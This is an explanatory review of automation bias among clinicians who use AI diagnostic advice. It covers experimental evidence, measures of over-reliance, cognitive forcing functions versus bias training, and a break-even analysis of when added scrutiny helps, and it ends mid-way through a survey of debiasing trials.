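# Bias training and cognitive forcing functions for clinicians who use AI advice

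## Wrong AI advice and the two remedies

Many clinicians now get advice from AI systems, which may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, or propose a diagnosis in a few fluent paragraphs. The clinician usually still makes the decision and is responsible for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, contrasts these systems with older instruments such as laboratory analysers, which supply data for the clinician to interpret. AI systems supply an interpretation, so the clinician has to assess the advice as well as the patient.

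Much of the advice that AI gives clinicians is good. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez describes, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. But every such system makes mistakes, and hospitals depend on clinicians to catch them, which clinicians often fail to do. Researchers have proposed two main remedies. Bias training teaches clinicians, before they make decisions, to recognise and resist biases, including those that AI advice triggers. A cognitive forcing function is a step built into the task or interface that requires the clinician to think before completing a decision.

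### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes two kinds of error that it produces, commission and omission. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on wrong output without examining it critically, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because the system labelled a harmless cyst as suspicious. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the system did not flag it.

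Errors of omission are easy to overlook because no wrong suggestion appears on the screen. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about daily practice. The direction is consistent with a warning in Health Education England's guidance for NHS staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, that clinicians under pressure may come to read a missing flag as a sign of low risk.

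Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. It is behaviour that researchers can observe, whereas automation bias is a tendency in a person. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, pairs automation bias with "algorithmic aversion", a tendency to reject what the system offers. Health Education England divides this aversion into general scepticism about AI and a habit of dismissing specific recommendations that contradict one's intuition. Any remedy for over-reliance must also account for under-reliance, because a clinician who ignored all AI advice would never over-rely on it but would lose its benefits.

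In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests a general problem with taking advice under uncertainty, not one specific to AI, although AI is a new source that produces a lot of advice.

### The mammography experiment of 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a much-cited early measurement of the problem, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI system, presented as real, suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

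Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers scored 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, scored 82.3% and 45.5%, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the suggested category was too high, the kind of error that sends healthy women for further tests.

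These numbers compare radiologists' accuracy on different mammograms, some with right advice and some with wrong. RSNA and Sánchez both describe the difference as a fall in accuracy, which wrongly suggests that the same radiologists had read the same images well without the AI. Right advice presumably raised the first figure while wrong advice lowered the second, and the 12 images with wrong advice may have been harder, so the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is larger than the harm that wrong advice did. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment showed that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but it didn't measure how often a real product misleads them.

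A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, came closer to isolating the harm because its nine readers examined each of 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The effect on inexperienced readers is hard to dismiss, but with so few readings per group, the result for the very experienced readers is weak evidence that seniority protects anyone, and it is hard to reconcile with the mammography figures.

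Both studies measured the problem but did not test a remedy. Dratsch did suggest some safeguards, including showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

### Two points at which to intervene

Both remedies draw on dual-process theory, the view that people think in two ways: fast and intuitive (System 1) and slow and analytical (System 2). In *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) give the example of a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes who arrives with a red, warm, painful leg. A clinician thinking fast recognises the pattern of cellulitis, a skin infection. A more careful history might reveal recent surgery and contraceptive pill use, which would suggest a blood clot as another possibility. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and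 Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI. They argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead follow a general rule they have formed about whether the system is competent. This saves effort and works well until the system errs. Deliberate checking is supposed to catch these errors, although Sánchez doubts that hasty thinking explains most diagnostic error.

Training is the earlier of the two remedies. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes a typical example, a lecture for first-year emergency medicine residents. By the end, they should be able to define dual-process theory, identify common biases, recognise situations in which errors are likely and discuss strategies for avoiding them. AI literacy training instead covers how AI systems work, how they fail and how to check their output. A pathologist might learn that a program trained on one collection of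 tissue images can make many more mistakes on images from another. Rosbach and colleagues saw this in their own tool, which was highly accurate on about half of the study's images but made substantial errors on the rest.

A lesson about bias can prevent an error only if several later steps succeed. According to *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a clinician has to become aware of bias, learn to detect it, decide to change, start using a strategy and then keep using it. At the bedside, the clinician also has to judge the direction and strength of the bias. Even someone who suspects a bias may be unable to overcome the conviction it has produced.

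Forcing functions skip most of those stages. A microwave oven, for example, stops when someone opens the door. The psychologist Donald Norman illustrated the idea in a 1988 book on the design of ordinary objects. AHRQ PSNet's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2016), a note from a US government patient-safety site, recommends the book as an introduction to design's role in safety. Croskerry and colleagues point out that hospitals make one dangerous mistake impossible on the wards by removing concentrated potassium solutions from them. A *cognitive* forcing function is usually gentler. It makes the clinician do some thinking before reaching an answer, though the answer can still be wrong.

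Some of these steps come from ordinary diagnosis. A checklist may require the clinician to go through a set of possible diagnoses before signing off. A diagnostic time-out is a pause for reconsidering the first impression. Or the clinician may have to rule out a named alternative, explaining why the swollen leg is not a clot. Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiment was by their account the first to test such designs against AI errors, add three that concern the timing of the advice:

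- The user makes a decision first and sees the AI's suggestion afterwards, with a chance to revise. This is the judge-first order; showing the advice at the outset is the AI-first order.
- The interface delays the suggestion. In their version a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- The suggestion stays hidden until the user asks for it.

Cognitive forcing functions differ in how much thought they require. A delay gives users time to think, but they may not use it for that. Buçinca and colleagues call advice on request a light form of forcing, since a user can click the button by reflex every time. The judge-first order requires more thought. Health Education England's guidance reports it as a proposal from the people it interviewed: the clinician records an opinion, sees the AI's, and then records whether the opinion has changed. The clinician notices any conflict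 at once, whereas a clinician who sees the AI's opinion first may never form their own. The interviewees wanted the recording to be as automatic as possible so that it wouldn't become another clerical chore. The guidance also mentions that clinicians who see advice late may be more likely to reject it when they shouldn't.

### Taught habits and built-in steps

The literature uses nearly the same name for both remedies, which causes trouble. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, later a co-author of the 2013 review, proposed "cognitive forcing strategies" for emergency medicine in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*. He argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that clinicians can learn to prevent them through metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. He described universal, generic and specific strategies, with the specific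 ones aimed at known pitfalls. Hartigan and colleagues give an example of a rule in this spirit, which is to look for a second fracture after finding one on an X-ray of the hand.

The X-ray software does not make the doctor look, so the rule works only if the doctor remembers it and chooses to apply it. A cognitive forcing strategy in Croskerry's sense is therefore a mental habit, and teaching it is a form of training.

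The 2013 review by Croskerry and colleagues blurred the distinction between education and forcing functions. They listed cognitive forcing strategies in two tables, once among the educational strategies and once among the forcing functions, as special cases that clinicians must internalise and apply deliberately. They also defined cognitive forcing *functions* as rules that depend on the clinician consciously taking a mental step. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues used the same term for interventions at the moment of decision, and contrasted them with education. A search for trials of "cognitive forcing" will therefore find both seminars for medical students and screens that withhold the AI's answer.

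A forcing function makes a step happen even if the clinician forgets it. For example, software may not accept a diagnosis until the clinician has entered an alternative. A clinician who has only learned in a workshop to think of an alternative may forget to do so. Checklists and time-outs can work either way. A card in a coat pocket only reminds the clinician of a habit, while a form that blocks the next screen has to be completed. This matters when interpreting trials. If students who attended a seminar on forcing strategies keep making the same errors, that is evidence against the seminar, but the trial has not tested software that requires the step.

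### How to count over-reliance

Researchers need a measure of over-reliance to find out whether a remedy works. The obvious measure, how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice, is misleading.

In a hypothetical study, 100 radiologists read the same scan, which shows a harmless finding. Working alone, 70 call it harmless and 30 call it cancer. The AI then wrongly suggests cancer, and 14 of the 70 who were right change their minds. The 30 who were wrong keep their answer. A researcher who saw only the final answers would find that 44 radiologists agree with the AI and would report over-reliance of 44%, but 30 of those 44 had made the error before they saw the advice.

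| First judgement | After the AI's wrong advice | Radiologists | Counting agreement | Counting abandoned correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 56 | Appropriate | Resisted the advice |
| Correct | Wrong | 14 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | Appropriate | Left out |

The two ways of counting correspond to what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the traditional view and the appropriateness view. The review covers 22 experiments, most of them with lay people, and each view appears in ten. Counting agreement is still common in medicine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee radiologists, recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect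 suggestion. This rule also counts as biased the residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

The stricter count looks only at people who were right to begin with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance in this way, as a correct first decision that the user changes after wrong advice, and notes that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision and the advice already agree. The usual statistic is relative self-reliance:

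relative self-reliance = correct first judgements kept after wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements that met wrong advice

In the example this is 56 ÷ 70, or 80%, and over-reliance is the remaining 20%. A companion statistic, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after right advice. Researchers need both statistics. Suppose a hospital introduces a warning message, and relative self-reliance rises from 80% to 90% while relative AI reliance drops from 60% to 40%. The clinicians have become harder to persuade, whether the advice is good or bad, and there is no sign that they have become better at telling good advice from bad.

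The stricter count leaves out the 30 radiologists who were wrong from the start, so it can't measure what Health Education England's guidance calls confirmation bias. Some of these radiologists might have reconsidered if the AI had not confirmed their mistake.

Even studies that count abandoned judgements can produce figures that aren't comparable, because they divide by different totals. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 7% of the AI-assisted evaluations, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after a wrong AI prediction. Earlier studies in other specialties had found 6% to 11%. But the 7% is a share of all AI-assisted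 evaluations, including those in which the AI was right and so could not have caused this error. If the 100 imaginary radiologists each read nine more scans with correct advice, their over-reliance by this method would be 14 in 1,000, or 1.4%, although they would be just as likely to follow wrong advice as before. The two-week gap also adds noise, since an expert whose estimate is close to 25% may cross the threshold on a second look even without AI advice.

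Where the judgement is a number, researchers can also measure how far it moved. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. General practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI averaged about 0.54 in a study that Rosbach and colleagues cite. That average isn't evidence of bias by itself, because moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. The measure also doesn't account for whether the AI was right.

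All of these before-and-after measures require a recorded first judgement, and recording one is itself a forcing function. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a decision before showing them the AI's, so most of this research was on people who already worked in the judge-first order. In the AI-first order there is no first judgement to abandon. Researchers can instead have a comparable group, or the same readers on another occasion, judge the same cases without AI. In the invented example, 30% of unaided radiologists and 44% of assisted ones would call the harmless finding cancer, so the net harm of the advice is 14 percentage points.

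## Why the remedies might work or fail

Suppose a radiologist correctly judges a breast finding harmless, and the AI then labels it suspicious. For bias training to prevent an error, she has to know that AI advice can sway a radiologist's judgement towards it, notice this happening on the image in front of her, want to correct for it even with other scans waiting, and correct by the right amount.

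The sequence follows a 1994 paper by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke on why people struggle to undo unwanted influences on their judgement. It can easily fail because every step has to succeed. If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about 24% of the time.

### What training has to achieve

A lecture can teach clinicians about a bias, but noticing it in their own judgment is harder. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), a chapter that updates a 1994 argument, describes a law partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race affected her view. She can't settle this by introspection, because she has no access to how she formed her impression of him. A radiologist is in much the same position when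 an AI flags a finding and it then looks suspicious to her too. The AI may have drawn her attention to a real feature, or it may only have persuaded her that there was one.

Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, argue that medical schools should teach about biases, but they acknowledge that physicians who know about biases may not believe themselves vulnerable to them.

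Correcting by the right amount is a separate problem. Wilson and Brekke, in passages reprinted by the economics website Econlib (2010), survey studies that warned people about a biasing influence. Some warnings removed the bias, some had no effect, and others led people to correct too little or too much. Overcorrection occurred in priming experiments, in which researchers bring an idea to mind before an unrelated task. People who have been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but those who realised that an arbitrary event had prompted the thought often rated the stranger as *less* kind. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* describes the same reversal in an experiment that reminded half of its 83 university students of the earlier task.

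Those students had a simple task, since the prime was irrelevant and they should have given it no weight. AI advice is usually informative, so the right weight is seldom zero and varies from case to case. A clinician who understands automation bias still doesn't know how far to trust a particular system on a particular kind of image. AI literacy training could in principle teach her this if it covered where the system fails. A general warning about bias could not, and might turn over-reliance into under-reliance.

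### What a forced step leaves to the clinician

When software won't accept a diagnosis without an alternative, clinicians have to enter one in every case, whether or not they know about automation bias, notice it or want to check. This helps only if they think the alternative through, know enough to do that well, and act on what they find.

Any of these remedies can fail without the software detecting it. In the case of the swollen leg, a doctor can complete the form without making the diagnosis any safer, by typing "blood clot" into the box for an alternative, asking the patient nothing about recent surgery, and signing off on a skin infection. A doctor who never learned that contraceptive pills raise the risk of clots might fill in the box conscientiously and still dismiss the correct diagnosis.

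According to *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), all the debiasing approaches it covers depend on a deliberate break from intuitive thinking, which a forced step can prompt but can't guarantee. The paper also acknowledges that a clinician may reason slowly and carefully with a flawed rule.

These remedies can fail with AI in a way that older checklists did not, because clinicians can hand the required thinking to the AI. A doctor whose software demands an alternative diagnosis, for example, can ask a chatbot for one. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses the term "metacognitive offloading" for when a clinician stops judging independently whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the AI's output fits the case. Greengrass therefore proposes that a support system should display uncertainty and unresolved alternatives but never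 declare the reasoning sound, because the system would then be doing the monitoring it was meant to encourage in clinicians.

### Missing knowledge and slow mistakes

Both remedies assume that more deliberate thought would catch the error. Geoff Norman, Sandra Monteiro and several co-authors challenged this assumption in 2017, and members of the group have since extended the argument. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, hold that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking because clinicians lack access to the right knowledge. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, compare the two kinds of thinking to engines and knowledge to the fuel. On their account, the problem lies in the knowledge, so a clinician gains little by switching from one kind of thinking to the other.

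Pelaccia and colleagues draw on two studies of viewing time. In one, residents and senior staff saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and one second, and judged whether each was normal. They were right roughly 70% to 83% of the time, and longer viewing helped only a little. In the second study, the time limits ranged from 1 to 20 seconds. Longer viewing slightly raised the share of abnormalities that readers detected, but it also raised false alarms, and overall accuracy was nearly constant between 5 and 20 seconds. These results are discouraging for any forcing function that consists only of a delay. Pelaccia and colleagues also point out that faster diagnoses tend to be more accurate, but this is weaker evidence because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right.

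Slow thinking can also lead to errors. Hartigan and colleagues observe that physicians who deliberate may override their own sound judgement and defer to a senior colleague or an external resource. They may also miss a rare disease because they reasoned correctly from probabilities. The first error is important here because an AI system is an external resource. A clinician can think carefully and still follow wrong advice because she concludes that the system was probably trained on more cases than she has seen.

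Royce and colleagues, replying directly to the 2017 critique, cite an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts, 20% of which involved diagnostic error. Reviewers found a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of the diagnostic cases and a knowledge deficit in 3% of all the malpractice cases. Because the two percentages have different bases, the contrast is smaller than it looks. If every knowledge deficit led to a diagnostic error, such deficits would account for about 15% of the diagnostic cases. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites a separate study of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals that also put knowledge deficits at around 3%.

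A deeper problem with such reviews is that the reviewers know how the case ended. A malpractice file always shows that the diagnosis was wrong, or at least that someone alleged it was. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written accounts of cases. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, and they found twice as many biases when the last sentence of the account revealed that the diagnosis was wrong.

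The two sides may also be describing some of the same errors in different words. Royce and colleagues report that in the cases classed as knowledge deficits, the doctor was familiar with the diagnosis but did not consider it. They see this as a failure of reasoning, while Norman and colleagues see it as a lack of access to the relevant knowledge. Malpractice records can't show which description is right, but trials can test whether teaching about bias or teaching about diseases prevents more errors.

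Defenders of bias training argue that the unsuccessful trials tested weak interventions. In one trial, Norman and colleagues told some second-year residents to diagnose computer-based cases as quickly as possible and others to be thorough and reflective. Accuracy did not differ between the groups. Royce and colleagues object that the groups' times differed by an average of only 20 seconds per case, and that nobody taught the reflective group anything about bias or how to reflect. One case was also a classic presentation of carbon monoxide poisoning, which a senior resident would recognise halfway through, and further analysis would not change the diagnosis. These are fair criticisms of the trial as a test of bias training, but it is still a valid test of merely telling people to slow down.

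Royce and colleagues also concede that debiasing strategies are unlikely to help learners who lack the underlying knowledge, which brings them closer to Norman's position. Sánchez concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree. Medical educators have not settled on that view, and a recent teaching guide, *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, still attributes errors largely to bias rather than missing knowledge.

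The dispute is about diagnostic error in general, and it applies to some errors that start with AI advice more than to others. Over-reliance, in the strict sense, means that the clinician was right first and then changed her mind, so she had at least some of the relevant knowledge. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation for these errors, although knowledge probably affects how firmly she holds to her first answer. In the 2023 mammography experiment, the least experienced readers did worst when the AI was wrong. The objection is strongest for clinicians who were already wrong before the AI agreed with them. A pause will not help them unless they can think of a better answer, but teaching them about the disease might.

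It is also a weaker argument against the judge-first order than against delays and reflection prompts, because a first judgement does not have to be slow to be useful. A radiologist's quick impression, recorded before she sees the AI's label, is still a second opinion that the AI has not influenced.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains over-reliance differently, as a strategic choice rather than an inevitable weakness of human thought. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, often without being aware of it. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, but people will check it when checking is easy enough, particularly when it is much easier than solving the problem themselves.

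Five studies with 731 participants tested this using mazes. Online workers were asked which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

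Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no difference on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25, presumably because tracing the route instead of solving the maze saved less effort on smaller mazes. Participants who saw no route relied more on wrong suggestions as the mazes became harder. In other studies in the series, a route written as a string of directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to check than a highlighted one, and over-reliance was lower when the explanation was easier to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the final study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

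Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 case in 20 and a careful check catches half of its errors. A doctor then has to check 40 cases, on average, to catch one error. If each check takes two minutes, that is 80 minutes of work, and a doctor with a full waiting room may skip the checks even if her reasoning is sound. If each check takes ten seconds, the total is under seven minutes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues regard forcing functions as changes in the effort needed to accept or check the AI's advice. A 30-second delay adds to the effort of accepting the advice but doesn't make checking it easier. The judge-first order makes the clinician solve the problem before she sees the AI's answer, after which comparing the two answers takes little extra effort. However, she has to do this work in every case, including the many in which the AI is right. A lecture on bias doesn't change the effort required, but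 it might convince a clinician that checking is more useful by showing her that the AI is wrong more often than she thought.

It is unclear how far the maze results apply to medicine. The participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, needed no specialist knowledge and could see the AI's mistake drawn on the screen. Clinical systems rarely show their errors so plainly. A highlighted patch on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, but an error there is not as obvious as a path drawn through a maze wall. Doctors also have far more at stake than the participants did, which on this account should make them check more, but they have less time to do it.

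### How much scrutiny AI advice deserves

In a 2026 article in the journal NEJM AI responding to a trial of clinicians with AI training, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu question whether it is always right to get clinicians to check AI advice more. They argue that the harm from wrong AI advice resembles the harm from any wrong information. A mislabelled blood sample or a mistaken referral letter will also mislead doctors, and few people would conclude that doctors should distrust laboratories. This argument fits the experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert.

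If Zwaan and her co-authors are right, a fall in accuracy after wrong advice does not by itself show that clinicians are biased. They may just be using the advice, as they should when it is usually good. The right amount of scrutiny depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate, and on whether they make different errors.

Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong and a clinician working alone gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, she would be right in 8 of the AI's 10 failures and wrong in 18 of its 90 successes. They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. Scrutinizing the AI's advice helps if it lets her identify the other eight. If she keeps her own answer every time they disagree, she gains eight correct answers but loses 18, compared with always following the AI. Now suppose the AI's 10 errors all fall among her 20. They disagree in only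 10 cases, and the AI is right in all of them. She then has nothing to gain by overriding it, unless she can bring in information that neither of them used at first.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a large language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' small gain from using the model looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance, although Goh and colleagues suggest that unskilled prompting may also explain it.

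Later models have widened the gap on difficult cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real-world cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 of those cases they reviewed. On another 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Greengrass cites a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which a large language model beat physician baselines in several experiments, including a blinded second-opinion task with emergency department cases.

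Emanuel and colleagues conclude that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician correct it is likely to make the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were more accurate than the AI, but produced worse results than AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

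Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, and two of the four authors have financial interests in AI companies. Physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an intermittent heart rhythm disorder) and on cases with atypical features. Those exceptions matter for Zwaan's second condition because a system can be more accurate overall and still fail where a physician would not. Even so, the older assumption that the machine is the main hazard and a careful doctor guards against it no longer holds for every diagnostic task.

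### When forcing prevents more errors than it causes

A short calculation brings these considerations together. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, so that its advice is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases. Suppose a forcing function lowers over-reliance by *d*, measured among the cases in which the advice is wrong. Suppose it also raises the rate at which clinicians reject good advice by *r*, measured among the cases in which the advice is right. The forcing function then prevents more errors than it causes only if

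(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *r*

which is the same as saying that *a* must be below *d* ÷ (*d* + *r*).

With invented but plausible values of *d* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.02, the break-even accuracy is 0.15 ÷ 0.17, or about 88%. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

| AI accuracy | Errors prevented when advice is wrong | Errors added when advice is right | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37.5 | 15 | 22.5 fewer errors |
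| 88% | 18 | 17.6 | 0.4 fewer errors |
| 90% | 15 | 18 | 3 more errors |
| 95% | 7.5 | 19 | 11.5 more errors |

The effect on clinicians is identical in every row. At 90% accuracy the same forcing function does harm because there are nine times as many chances to reject good advice as to catch bad advice. To break even, it would have to reduce over-reliance by nine times as much as it increased wrongful rejection, or by nineteen times as much at 95% accuracy. The same inequality applies to training and anything else that makes clinicians more sceptical. The relevant figure is the AI's accuracy on the cases a clinic sees, which may be well below the advertised accuracy.

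The calculation assumes that a clinician who rejects correct advice is wrong, which is true whenever there is only one correct answer. It also assumes that a clinician who rejects wrong advice is right. That is true for yes-or-no questions, but a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. If rejecting wrong advice leads to the correct answer only 60% of the time, the break-even accuracy falls from 88% to about 82%.

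If only 16% of departures were correct on very hard cases, roughly the physicians' success rate on the complex cases described above, the break-even accuracy would fall to about 55%. Forcing would then do slightly more harm than good even with an AI that was right only 60% of the time, because the physicians would seldom have a better answer.

The table counts every error equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If each error that forcing prevented were three times as serious as each one it added, the break-even accuracy would rise to about 96%. Depending on the task, the added errors could just as easily be the more serious ones. The table also leaves out time. A 30-second step in 1,000 cases takes more than eight hours, or about 22 minutes for each net error prevented at 75% accuracy.

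The table also assumes that the forcing step appears in every case. Suppose an AI that is 90% accurate overall flags 200 of 1,000 cases as uncertain and is right in only 60% of those. Using the step in only those 200 cases would prevent 12 errors and add 2.4, leaving 9.6 fewer errors overall, whereas using it in all 1,000 cases left three more. This works only if the AI is more often wrong in the cases it flags. If it is wrong in a case it does not flag, the clinician gets no prompt to check.

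## Diagnostic trials without AI

Researchers borrowed both remedies for AI advice from work on ordinary diagnosis, where educators had tried teaching clinicians about bias and prompting them to think again. Buçinca and colleagues also took from that work the claim that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than education does, and later papers on AI have repeated it. Nearly all the trials behind the claim used vignettes, many written to provoke a particular mistake.

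### Lessons about bias

The best-known negative result comes from *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014), which tested whether medical students at McMaster University in Canada could learn Croskerry's forcing strategies. During a four-week rotation in emergency medicine, 145 final-year students attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing (stopping the search after finding one diagnosis) and availability bias (favouring a diagnosis because examples of it come easily to mind). They practised on cases, received feedback and learned to monitor their own thinking. Another 46 students had the 90 minutes for private study.

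More than three weeks later, all the students took an exam with six test cases among its 48 questions. Two of the cases contained a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated finger on an X-ray that also showed a broken bone in the hand. Of the trained students, 52% looked for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the others. Among those who looked, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the others found it. In two other cases, the correct diagnosis was uncommon and a common one was tempting. About 45% of each group got these right.

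The last two cases had no second diagnosis, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained ones reported one. Both groups were at least as likely to report a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to recognise a second diagnosis, so more searching would not have helped them much.

Sherbino and colleagues assigned whole rotations to the seminar or to private study instead of randomising students, and a curriculum change cut short the recruitment of controls. With so few controls, the trial could not reliably detect a benefit smaller than about 20 percentage points. The students may also have forgotten the seminar by the time of the exam, although an earlier pilot by the same group had found no effect immediately after teaching.

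Much of the other research on bias training measured only what people knew about bias. Hartigan and colleagues describe a long-running curriculum that made internal medicine residents better at recognising biases, but its evaluators did not examine whether errors fell. They also describe a workshop for family medicine residents that went further than most by having trained faculty help them apply the lessons to their own clinic patients, but the residents became no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias.

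Some results are more favourable. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a quasi-experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a control group on five cases with biases built into them. The largest reported success is in Jenkins and Youngstrom's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection* (2016), a trial of 137 American mental health professionals with an average of 8.6 years' experience. All of them watched a short online presentation on bipolar disorder in children, which clinicians both miss and over-diagnose. The 56 in the training group also learned about common biases and ways to counter them. The whole intervention took less than 30 minutes.

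Everyone then assessed the same four vignettes. The professionals who had received the half-hour training made an average of 1.5 errors, and the controls made 3.0. One vignette described a depressed 14-year-old girl, and the correct response was to consider whether she had also had episodes of mania. In the training group, 23% made an error on this case, compared with 69% of the controls. On a case of a boy with both mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the figures were 29% and 59%.

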